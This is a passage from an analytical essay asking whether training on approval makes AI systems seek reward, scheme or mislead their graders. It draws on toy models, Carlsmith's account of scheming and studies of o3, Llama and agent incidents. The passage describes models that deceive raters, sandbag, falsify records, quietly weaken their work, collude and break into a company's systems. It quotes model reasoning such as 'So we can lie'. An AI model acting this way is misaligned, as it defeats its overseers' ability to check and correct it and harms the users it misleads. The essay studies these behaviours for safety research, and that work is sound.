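There is no evidence so far that any AI developer has shopped for an auditor. The Illinois audits have not begun, so there are no auditor dismissals or required opinions to examine. Fears of auditor shopping in AI are based on how the rules allocate power and on the experience of financial auditing.

Evidence may remain scarce even after 2028. The Illinois reports must name the people who worked on the audit and carry the lead auditor's signature. If developers don't redact the names, researchers could follow individual auditors from client to client, as they have done in China. But the companies in Lennox's American sample dismissed their auditors only about 4% of the time. If the law covered ten AI developers and they behaved similarly, they would dismiss roughly one auditor every two years. That is too few cases to find a statistical pattern, so investigators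 would need documents or testimony about why a particular auditor left.

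## When does selection produce a system that aims at approval?

An auditor can keep his clients by being lenient without knowing that this is why they stay. A chatbot early in training is in a similar position, because training makes answers that raters approve of more common, whether or not the chatbot cares about approval. But a language model can also reason about the people and programs that grade it. If this reasoning earns more reward, training makes it more common too, and can produce a system that aims at approval even though the update rule has no aims.

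### How a thought about the grader spreads

Suppose developers train a model to write programs and reward it whenever a program passes a set of automatic tests. In 99 attempts out of 100, the model's reasoning covers only the program. In the other, it also covers what the tests might check, and the model works more carefully on those parts of the program. If such attempts pass more often, their share grows, as the replicator equation predicts for any behavior with above-average reward.

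After enough training of this kind, the model would behave differently if it were guaranteed to pass. By the counterfactual test, it therefore intends to pass, even if its developers wanted only working programs.

Training on approval doesn't have to produce a system that aims at it. In the extreme case, a model could earn full reward by memorising a good answer to every training problem, without representing reward at all. This is the possibility behind Turner's argument. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) treats reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary with the task. A model might please users out of habit in ordinary conversation but reason about graders when a programming task resembles the ones it met in training.

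### A race between two skills

*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, uses a small mathematical model to ask when reasoning about reward wins. Every attempt at a task either involves such reasoning or doesn't. Let p be the chance that it does, s the average reward when it does, and l the average reward when it doesn't. The essay calls l the local skill, because it comes from habits and know-how that suit a particular task. Then

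expected reward = p·s + (1 − p)·l.

The difference s − l is the skill gap. Training raises p while the gap is positive and lowers p once it turns negative. But both skills improve with practice, and either can in principle reach 100%. The essay calls the speed of improvement learnability. If reward-seeking is rare, nearly all the practice goes to local skill.

The model tracks each quantity by its log-odds, which for p is log(p/(1 − p)). If training moves each of them in the direction that raises expected reward, and all the learnabilities are 1, the log-odds change at these rates:

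- for p, p(1 − p)(s − l)
- for s, p·s(1 − s)
- for l, (1 − p)·l(1 − l)

If a model reasons about reward in 1% of its attempts, and earns 0.6 when it does and 0.5 when it doesn't, the log-odds of reward-seeking rise at 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.001 per unit of time. The log-odds of local skill rise at 0.99 × 0.25, or about 0.25, which is 250 times as fast. After roughly 1.7 units of time, local skill earns as much as reward-seeking, and the share of attempts that reason about reward has risen from 1% to 1.0008%. Local skill then earns more, and reward-seeking becomes rarer.

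So on a single task, a positive skill gap is not enough for reward-seeking to win, even though reward-seeking worked better at the start. It could still win if its skill were much easier to learn. At a frequency of 1%, that skill would need to be 99 times as learnable as local skill to make up for the lack of practice.

### One task and a thousand

What a model learns on one task can carry over to others, as a general tendency to flatter does. *Physics of RL* calls this transfer. Reasoning about graders may transfer well, while knowledge of one programming library's quirks may not.

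Now suppose the same model has 1,000 tasks, and that reward-seeking transfers fully between them (an improvement on one task counts on all the others) while local skill doesn't transfer at all. The log-odds of p now rise at about 1 per unit of time instead of 0.001. The log-odds of the reward-seeking skill rise at 2.4, against 0.25 for local skill. If we solve the equations in small time steps, reward-seeking makes up half of all attempts after about 0.47 units of time. Local skill has reached only 53% by then, and it hardly improves afterwards because the model rarely uses it.

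This result requires both the habit of thinking about the grader and the skill of turning those thoughts into reward to carry over to new tasks. If only the habit carries over, reward-seeking peaks at about 5% of attempts and then collapses, because local skill catches up in time. In that case, it would take about 1,200 tasks for reward-seeking to win.

If both carry over, far fewer than 1,000 tasks are enough. With 99 tasks, reward-seeking in 1% of attempts gets as much total practice as local skill gets from the other 99% of attempts at a single task. The reward-seeking skill then stays ahead, and p keeps rising throughout training. In general, (1 − p)/p tasks are sufficient, using the starting value of p. A model that starts with reward-seeking in 0.1% of attempts would need at most 999.

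*Physics of RL* reports the same pattern in its own examples. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks it needs, and the relation is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. The pattern held in simulations with up to 10,000 tasks that differed in starting skill, learnability and similarity to one another. These simulations still assumed that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skill.

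### What if other skills transfer too?

One commenter on the essay pointed out that arithmetic also helps with many tasks and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. This objection is stronger than it may seem, because if local skill also transfers fully, all three rates in the example rise a thousandfold. Training on 1,000 tasks is then equivalent to training faster on one, and reward-seeking again never exceeds 1.0008%.

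Even a little transfer of local skill between tasks can change the outcome. Suppose an improvement in local skill on one task counts a tenth as much on every other task. Then, however many tasks the developers add, reward-seeking learns less than ten times as fast as it would if it competed with local skill on a single task. In the example, p reaches only about 1.01% before it starts to fall, so adding tasks would never be enough. The number of different tasks therefore matters only if they have little in common except that somebody grades them.

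Reward-seeking may also lose some reward, because working out what a grader wants takes time and developers sometimes penalise long reasoning. If reward-seeking earns a fifth of whatever reward local skill leaves unearned, local skill of 50% gives the 60% in the example. If the extra reasoning is penalised by 0.02 per attempt, reward-seeking lowers total reward once local skill passes 90%. Another commenter argued similarly that training shouldn't favour reward-seeking if it merely depends on local skill. The essay suggests in a footnote that reward-seeking would win more easily if it could draw on local skill, but its model doesn't include a penalty for the reasoning.

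Its author warns against taking the details seriously. The model sorts every attempt into one of two classes, treats reward-seeking as a single quantity, adds up transfers in a simple sum and assumes that neither kind of skill improves the other. Nobody has yet fitted it to real training. The author considers existing training runs too tangled for a test and proposes building small models with a known skill gap instead. Researchers would first fine-tune these models to make reward-seeking more common, then train them on single tasks and on groups of tasks, and measure what transfers. Højmark and colleagues found a growing tendency to side with the grader during one OpenAI training run, but that alone doesn't show that the variety of tasks caused it.

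A further objection is that the two classes leave out some systems, since a model may plan ahead without treating its own grading as something it can influence, or do the second without the first. A commenter imagines an AI system rewarded according to a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. It might seize control of its reward signal, force the user to exercise, or suggest a pleasant routine. A system that forced the user to exercise could plan its coercion carefully without ever thinking about reward. Similarly, a chatbot that had learned to want its users pleased might deceive them on purpose without ever considering approval in training. Training could therefore produce deliberate manipulation without producing a reward-seeker.

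Conversely, a reward-seeker may behave well. In a reply to the comment, the author gives the example of a model that reasons about what a good grader would reward.

### Equal reward, different motives

A model acting out of habit and a model seeking reward can earn the same reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds that a model that does what training rewards in order to pursue a later goal could earn as much as either.

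The kind of model developers get can depend on what it was like before it was rewarded. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) considers a model with two motives that succeed equally often in training. Outside training, one leads to good behaviour and the other to bad. Whichever motive is more common at the start becomes dominant, as with the equally approved answers of Barzdukas and colleagues. Runs that began with different mixtures of the two motives had identical success rates throughout training, but only the run that began with more of the good motive behaved well afterwards.

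Geodesic also considers an honest method that solves 80% of tasks and a form of cheating that always works. Suppose the model starts by failing in 90% of attempts, being honest in 9% and cheating in 1%. Under the ordinary gradient, the score for honesty at first rises about seven times as fast as the score for cheating, because the model tries honesty more often. But even when nearly all attempts are honest, cheating still receives 0.2 more reward on average, and with enough further training it replaces honesty. A developer who stops training early would see an honest model. The results also depend on chance, because the algorithm learns only from the attempts it samples. At the start, a batch of 20 attempts has an 18% chance of including at least one that cheats, so two runs from the same starting point can produce different results.

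A training update may also change a model's belief and leave its motive alone. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a well-meaning model that loses reward because it won't write the answer a faulty test expects directly into its code. Training might make the model want to cheat, or it might make the model believe that its developers want the answer written in. In the second case, the model still intends to do what its developers want, and could stop writing in answers if they convinced it that they didn't want this. It resembles the sincere auditor more than the one who gives way.

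### Approval now, or power later

A model that aims at approval may want it for its own sake or as a means to something else. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls the first kind a reward-on-the-episode seeker. An episode is the period over which training pushes the model to get results, such as one conversation or one programming task. This kind of model wants a high reward for the episode and does not care what happens afterward. A schemer does well in training because it expects good performance to bring power later, for itself or for other AI systems. It pretends to behave well while its overseers can still correct it.

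By the counterfactual test, both the reward-seeker and the schemer intend the approval, even though the schemer wants it only as a means to a later end. To tell them apart, one would have to guarantee that later end. If developers could convince a model that they would release it unchanged whatever it scored, a schemer that wanted only to survive training would no longer have a reason to seek a high score, while a reward-seeker would still try to get one. Højmark and colleagues' measure of reward-seeking does not separate the two, since both do what they believe the grader rewards.

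The difference matters most for whether a model would act against its developers. Carlsmith imagines a case in which AI systems could not take control from humans for at least six months. A schemer could start preparing for a takeover at once, but a model that cares only about its reward in an episode shorter than that would have no motive to help, and might report other systems' plans if doing so earned it more reward.

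A schemer might also hide its abilities from its developers. Carlsmith imagines developers asking a model to break into a computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. They can easily check whether the model succeeded, so a reward-seeker has good reason to try. A schemer may fail deliberately, even though it gives up some reward. When work is hard to check, a reward-seeker may produce something that merely looks good to a weak supervisor. A schemer may do the same and also build in flaws that it plans to exploit.

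A reward-seeker's short horizon is less reassuring if the episode is longer than it appears. If developers sometimes change old rewards, a model could come to care about protecting its reward record from later edits. It would then have a reason to keep power indefinitely, even though its developers thought they had trained it on short tasks.

### What scheming needs besides selection

Selection for approval doesn't guarantee reward-seeking, let alone scheming. In Carlsmith's account, a schemer must understand that it is in training and know what training rewards. It must also care about what happens after the episode and believe that a high reward now is a good way to get power later.

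Training may well teach a model to understand its own situation, because that helps with many tasks. Long-term goals are harder to explain. Training doesn't favor models with or without such a goal if both earn the same reward, but it works against the goal whenever the goal leads a model to give up reward. Suppose that schemers deliberately fail 2% of their tasks and honest models never fail. If schemers start out ten times as common as honest models, then under the replicator equation honest models are more than five times as common as schemers after 200 units of time. A schemer that waits until after training to act would escape this penalty.

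The goals might also be there from the start. In a March 2026 post, Anders and Alex point out that the text models first learn from often refers to an AI system by a single name, as though all its copies were one individual. A model might therefore start out pursuing reward for all its copies, beyond the current episode, and continue if training does little to discourage it. Developers may also encourage long-term goals by training models on projects that last for months. Carlsmith suggests reducing the risk by using shorter tasks and by trying to expose long-term goals before the model understands its situation.

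More troublingly, training might turn an honest model into a schemer because scheming would earn more reward. But training changes a model in tiny steps, so each step towards scheming would have to raise reward, and a partly formed motive to scheme may be of no use. Carlsmith takes this objection seriously but doesn't think it settles the matter, since people once argued in the same way that eyes could not have evolved.

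A model with long-term goals and a good understanding of training might still have no reason to scheme. Training continues to adjust a model that performs well, so it may alter the model's goals even if the model performs well to protect them, as schemers are usually thought to do. The model must also expect those goals to gain enough power later to make up for what it gives up now. For example, if it gives up something worth 1 to it in the hope of 100 later, and sees a 10% chance that its goals survive and then a 5% chance that they gain power, the expected return is only 0.5. But many models might give up almost nothing by playing along, and for them even a small chance would be enough.

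The most general argument for expecting schemers is that almost any long-term goal could motivate good behaviour in training, while few short-term goals would. But the large number of possible goals doesn't make schemers likely if training works against all of them. Schemers have to spend time reasoning from their distant goal to the task at hand, which a reward-seeker or a model with good habits can skip. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* adds that a schemer that only pursues reward in training may gradually lose its original goal through disuse and become an ordinary reward-seeker.

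People disagree about whether scheming requires thinking about reward. *Physics of RL* treats reward-seeking as a necessary step towards scheming. One commenter agrees that a model must reason about training to protect its goals from training, but allows that a model could instead hide its goals only from developers' pre-release tests, which would not require it to think about its reward.

Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a model that is slightly better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and has learned from text and from human feedback on varied, long, real-world tasks. He called this a gut estimate. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that any estimate based on training rewards may miss the main influence on an AI system's motives, because a system that can reflect on its goals or pick up ideas from other systems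 could keep changing its motives after training ends.

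## Do trained models mislead raters as a side effect or on purpose?

Training on human approval can make a model better at misleading the people who judge it. A habit that happens to please raters is enough to explain this effect in the 2024 experiments. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is harder to explain that way. Some newer models reason about their graders before they act, and one changed its behaviour when researchers changed what it believed the grader wanted. In a few recorded cases, models also tried to make a grader or reviewer believe something false.

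### Wrong answers that raters approved

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model better at its task or only more convincing. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs to solve difficult problems. The researchers could check the first model's choices against the answers of other people who had worked without a time limit, and the second model's programs against a large set of software tests for each problem.

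They trained the first model in two separate runs, one with a reward model that predicted people's judgements of such arguments and the other with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot study had usually tried two or three simple tests on each program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

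They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program, and showed them answers from before and after training without saying which was which. The raters had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly.

| | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
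| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models were barely more accurate than before. With the specialised reward model, raters misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing. Raters used their full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

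After training, the question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The earlier version had sometimes contradicted itself. Incorrect programs also became harder to read, and some passed every test a rater wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on correct labels instead of imitations of human judgement. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled raters far less often. So most of the problem came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

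Selection alone could produce the result for programs. Suppose that of a model's 100 attempts at a problem, 1 is correct, 10 are wrong but pass the two simple tests, and 89 fail them. If training selected strongly for passing those tests, the model would write one correct program for every ten wrong ones. Its accuracy would rise from 1% to about 9%, and all its wrong programs would look right to a rater who ran only those two tests.

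The confusing code is further evidence for a side effect. Nobody read the programs during training, so the model couldn't have earned any reward by confusing a reader. The code must have become harder to follow for some other reason, perhaps because the same changes helped wrong programs pass the simple tests.

The researchers call the problem "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended". They mean that the developers did not intend it, which leaves open whether the model did. They also tried to detect it with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. In earlier research, a similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. On the RLHF model, the probe did little better than guessing. The model may not have been trying to deceive anyone, or the probe may have missed a different kind of deceit.

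### Flattery that looked good in tests

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 also fits the pattern of a habit of pleasing people. It combined the thumbs-up reward with other changes, such as better use of what the model remembered about each user, and OpenAI reports that each change had looked beneficial by itself. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The trials with users measured much the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged, so a habit that won approval in training was likely to win it again in the trials.

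*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, reproduces the company's first explanation, which called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". A disingenuous person knows better, but OpenAI's accounts contain no evidence that the model did. They describe the rewards and the tests, but not any reasoning by the model about how to get a click.

OpenAI reduced much of the flattery within days by changing the model's standing instructions, before it had finished restoring the old version. This doesn't settle the question of intent either, because the new instructions could have overridden a habit or shown a reward-seeking model that the people in charge now wanted something else.

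### Different advice for susceptible users

A model that manipulates only certain users seems more calculating than one that flatters everyone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how training with simulated users produced a model that targets certain users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that had already had safety training. They repeatedly trained it on ratings from other language models, which played the users.

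In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist and asked for support in doing something harmful, such as taking drugs. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. The trained chatbot learned to encourage the harmful behavior and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The same training also made larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, behave much worse.

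The researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible, so that only 2% rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. After training, the chatbot encouraged those users and gave the others appropriate advice. When the researchers gave it two descriptions that differed only in the user's character, it encouraged the dependent user and not the independent one. This chatbot and the original did not differ on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

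Selection can produce this kind of targeting, even though it looks intentional, if the chatbot receives information that distinguishes susceptible users from others. Suppose that encouragement scores 1 point more than sensible advice with a susceptible user and 1 point less with anyone else. If the chatbot couldn't tell users apart, encouragement would score 0.96 points less on average, and training would remove it. If the users' descriptions differ, training can make encouragement more common with susceptible users and rarer with everyone else. The chatbot only has to associate a kind of description with a kind of answer.

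Williams and colleagues found that the exact difference between the descriptions did not matter. The chatbot targeted susceptible users even when their descriptions did not call them gullible. This favours conditional selection, because the chatbot could use any clue that correlated with higher ratings without understanding that these users were easier to exploit.

Comparing the two descriptions comes close to testing intent, since little changes except how susceptible the user appears. But training had already rewarded the chatbot for responding to such descriptions, so a habit of encouraging users who seem dependent would give the same result as a plan to exploit them. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to give the trained chatbot a new fact about who can be influenced, one it could use only by reasoning about the fact's consequences.

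The researchers also tried to stop the harm by using another AI model to remove bad conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, the chatbot then stopped lying about bookings and instead tried to talk users out of travelling. This change of tactics would seem cunning in a person, but in the chatbot it can be explained by the filter alone. The filter caught lies more reliably than gentle discouragement, so the discouraging answers stayed in the data and kept earning approval.

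Williams and colleagues asked one trained chatbot to reason in a private scratchpad before it answered. Its notes almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and often expressed a willingness to deceive him for his own benefit. They rarely contained an openly harmful motive. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who find justifications for what they already want to do. The chatbot had not used a scratchpad during training, so training on answers alone had changed how it explained itself.

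If the notes accurately recorded the model's thinking, they would show an intention to manipulate. The researchers do not conclude this, because earlier work had found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. They also did not test real users. The results of Wen and colleagues make it more credible that training a model on real people's judgements can lead it to mislead them, although the raters in that study faced no comparable danger.

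### Models that write about their graders

Later researchers had more evidence, because developers began training models to reason at length in writing before they answer. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI published a study of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Højmark and colleagues, several of whom worked on the study, say it found many examples of models reasoning explicitly about how to pass coding tests and get a high score.

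In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), two of the researchers looked for the source of this reasoning by examining versions of o3 saved at different points in a stage of training that aimed to improve its abilities, before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about rewards, graders or monitoring that are not part of the scenario the model has been given, as when a player in a role-playing game uses knowledge his character lacks.

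Metagaming became more common during training, in tests of both the model's abilities and its conduct. In the conduct tests, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although developers had not trained it on tests of this kind. In one test, metagaming rose while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model also searched more often for the program that would grade it.

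Some of this reasoning was about deceiving an overseer. In one test, the model fills in a private survey that will decide what powers it receives, then must send a copy of its answers to a safety board. The board will refuse the powers if the answers make the model seem too eager for them. One transcript includes the words "This indicates they can't check. So we can lie", followed by a worry that a hidden evaluation might compare the two sets of answers. If the model acted on such a thought, it would be deliberately manipulating the board.

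But the thought may not have caused the misbehavior. During training, the model came to consider a wider range of possible rewards in the survey test, yet it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the beginning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't directly read the reason for such actions from the transcripts. They also point out that metagaming isn't harmful in itself, and that the model sometimes reasoned this way and then behaved well.

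In another test, the researchers told the model either that a high score on a set of questions would prevent its release or that a low score would. Over training, reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly only when a high score would prevent release, which gave the model a reason to fail on purpose. What the model wrote therefore depended on the consequences of its score, but the researchers did not vary what the grader wanted or could notice.

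Others dispute how to read the transcripts. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* expresses doubt that some of the published examples show metagaming. In a forum discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a commenter observes that a model often finds an elaborate interpretation under which its developers wanted the bad action. This resembles the chatbot that justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A model that believed its own interpretation would not be trying to fool its developers.

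### Does cheating spread?

Reward hacking means getting a reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader, for instance by altering a test instead of solving the problem. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic linked it to other kinds of misconduct. Højmark and colleagues report that models trained on overt reward hacking also misbehaved more in situations unlike those in training. They suggest that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

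This interpretation would make the models reward-seekers, but the spread of misconduct doesn't establish it. A model might instead have learned to act like a rule-breaking system in general, without caring about any grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of Anthropic's tests on the o3 versions and found no wider misbehaviour. Successful reward hacking had remained very rare in that part of o3's training, so their result is compatible with Anthropic's. The two results also suggest that a model can reason a lot about its grader without becoming generally malicious.

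Højmark and colleagues report a clearer case of manipulation from the documents Anthropic published with its Claude Mythos model in 2026. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a deliberately weakened solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A habit of pleasing graders would not easily explain why the model made its work worse to hide where the answers came from. However, this is a single incident, and the evidence for the motive is again the model's own account.

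### What written reasoning can prove

Reasoning about the grader is evidence of reward-seeking because a model that had only learned a habit of pleasing raters would be less likely to produce it. The evidence is stronger when the reasoning changes what the model does, as with the weakened solution, than when the model only mentions a grader. But a model may also write about graders because its training data included a lot of text about AI training.

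The absence of such reasoning is much weaker evidence. Højmark and colleagues ran tests designed to reveal reward-seeking on an early and a late version of o3. The two versions reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such actions without writing about the grader.

Suppose we think a model is as likely as not to be a reward-seeker, and that a reward-seeker mentions its grader in 30% of transcripts while any other model does so in 2%. One transcript that mentions the grader raises the probability of reward-seeking from 50% to 94%, but one without a mention lowers it only to 42%. Twenty transcripts without a mention would lower it to about 0.1% if the transcripts were independent. But if training had taught the reward-seeker never to mention graders, it wouldn't mention them in any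 of the twenty, and we would have learned almost nothing.

Such silence is a practical concern. In a test of whether o3 would falsify safety records, it metagamed in 54.9% of responses at the end of capabilities training and in 2.7% when OpenAI released it after safety training. Misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't know whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In a test with an impossible programming task, metagaming hardly fell, from 62.1% to 58.3%. They also report, though they haven't studied it in depth, that reasoning about reward increased when models that had already had safety training received further capabilities training (quoted in the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*).

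Researchers can sometimes look for unwritten thoughts in a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in another model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. An intervention like this is better evidence than a transcript because it shows that the representation affected what the model did.

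Behaviour in an ordinary test can mislead as well. Højmark and colleagues told models that users wanted one thing and the grader another. In one transcript, the model sided with the users because it thought graders would reward it for doing so. Someone who looked only at its choice would have concluded that it put users first, when it was trying to please the grader.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

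To avoid this problem, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs before the test instead of stating the grader's wishes in the prompt. They made two copies of the model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one programming style and users prefer the opposite, while in the other copy's documents these preferences are reversed. The documents never describe how an AI model responds, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.

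The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each used a particular style:

gap = (rate when the grader wants the style and users don't) − (rate when users want it and the grader doesn't).

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows users, and zero if it ignores both. The grader and users need opposing preferences because a helpful model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too. The researchers likewise made the grader's preferences conflict with those of the company's leadership and with an invented European law.

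The researchers first checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For the model trained to please a grader, one comparison between the grader and users gave a gap of 81 percentage points. The method identified the right favourite in most cases, but in three of four sets of tasks it found that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think they had not trained that model strongly enough.

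They then applied the method to four versions of o3 from its capabilities training. Across 14 sets of tasks, the model sided with the grader more strongly as training went on. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, leadership and the law against one another. A general improvement in absorbing documents would probably have changed those gaps too, so it is unlikely to explain the whole trend.

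The most revealing experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could complete its programming task only by using it. One copy learned from its documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time in the first case and 9% in the second, while the early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. Believing that the grader rewarded completion therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late version but only about 2 in the early one.

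A habit of pleasing raters can't easily explain this result. Both copies came from the same model and faced the same task, and neither had been rewarded for acting on its new belief. The late version had also broken its promise nearly 87% of the time before it read any documents. Its honesty after reading them seems to have depended largely on its new belief that the grader rewarded honesty.

The method also picked out models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. For one programming style, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a cheating version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in a cheating version of another model, Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned how these models cheated, so the models had probably learned something broader than a few tricks.

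The evidence for a rising trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short and simple. Training on invented documents may also change more than the intended belief. In the early version of o3, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. But the researchers used the same documents on both versions, so a bias in the documents can't by itself explain why the gap was so much larger in the late version.

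The experiment is strong evidence that o3 sought reward before its safety training, but it is less informative about whether the model deliberately manipulated the grader. In one transcript, the model planned to make the promise and then break it, and wrote "This is explicit deception". However, it was deceiving the supervisor by doing what it thought the grader would reward.

To test whether a model manipulates its grader, researchers would have to change what the grader can notice while keeping what it wants the same. They could teach two copies of the model that the grader wants working programs, but teach one copy that the grader runs every program and the other that the grader reads only the model's summary. A model that sought reward honestly would do the same work in both cases, while a manipulative model would falsely claim success more often when the grader read only the summary.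 The experiments on o3 varied what the grader wanted and did not make this comparison.

### An attack to find out how a scorer worked

The closest thing to such a comparison outside a controlled experiment arose by accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, examine the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts for its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

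Many of the agents had received unintentionally impossible tasks, and they started looking for a way to pass anyway. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concludes that the agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

The agents could already produce answers that the scorer would have accepted. They didn't rely on this because they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents' elaborate efforts to get around it followed from what they believed about the scorer, not from how it behaved. As with the invented documents, the belief came from something the agents had read, which makes reward-seeking a better explanation than habit.

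At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts also expressed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries, though the ones METR found were small trials. Wherever agents wrote about their reasons for altering the record, they were deliberately trying to mislead the automatic scorer, not people.

The agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning. The investigators suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their written reasoning. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" If the agents did not expect the scorer to read their reasoning, they had less reason to falsify it, so it is more believable than it would be from a model that expected a reader.

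A wish for reward doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing but would give the others useful information. Some of these volunteers thought they could no longer pass anyway, so they may have given up little. But the investigators also found that agents were generally inclined to help each other, even agents that recognised the attack as unethical. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to make a real sacrifice, although one that wanted reward for all its copies might.

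METR could have settled the matter by convincing the agents that the scorer made no such check and seeing whether they still tried to alter their records, but it had no access to the main model involved. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and they did not examine how training had produced the behaviour.

### Which explanation fits which case?

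The table gives the explanation that best fits each study or incident. The last column shows whether anyone changed only the grader's blind spots, or only the model's beliefs about the grader, and then checked whether the model's behaviour changed.

| Study or incident | Explanation best supported | Was there such a test? |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Pleasing habit | No, they compared models trained with different rewards |
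| Williams and colleagues | Pleasing habit that depends on the user | In part, but training had already rewarded responses to the same clues |
| GPT-4o update, as described by OpenAI | Pleasing habit | No |
| Written reasoning of o3, studied by Schoen and Nitishinskaya | Reward-seeking, with thoughts of manipulation in some transcripts | No, they changed what would follow from a high score |
| Højmark and colleagues | Reward-seeking | Yes, for beliefs about what the grader wants |
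| Hugging Face incident, investigated by METR | Reward-seeking and attempted manipulation of an automatic scorer | No, but the agents acted on a false belief about the scorer |

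## Do the remedies depend on whether the capture was intended?

Verdicts can be too lenient because somebody picked a lenient overseer, the overseer came to favour the party being overseen, or that party fooled the overseer. Each cause needs a different remedy, whether or not anybody intended the result. Intent still matters, because penalties and bonuses mostly influence people who know they are being lenient, and a system that means to mislead its overseer can prepare for a check.

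Courts face a similar problem with expert witnesses. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013) distinguishes the "hired gun" from the expert who unconsciously leans towards his own side and from the outlier whose fringe views happen to suit the client. Lawyers select the outlier for views he already holds, while the other two shift their opinions to suit the side that hired them. If courts drew experts by lot, lawyers could no longer seek out outliers, but experts might still lean towards whichever side they thought they were working for.

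### Drawing auditors by lot in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required audits of heavily polluting plants since 1996. Each plant hires and pays a private auditor, who measures its pollution three times a year and reports to the state's pollution board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed these arrangements. Under the old system, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors probably didn't take all the readings they reported.

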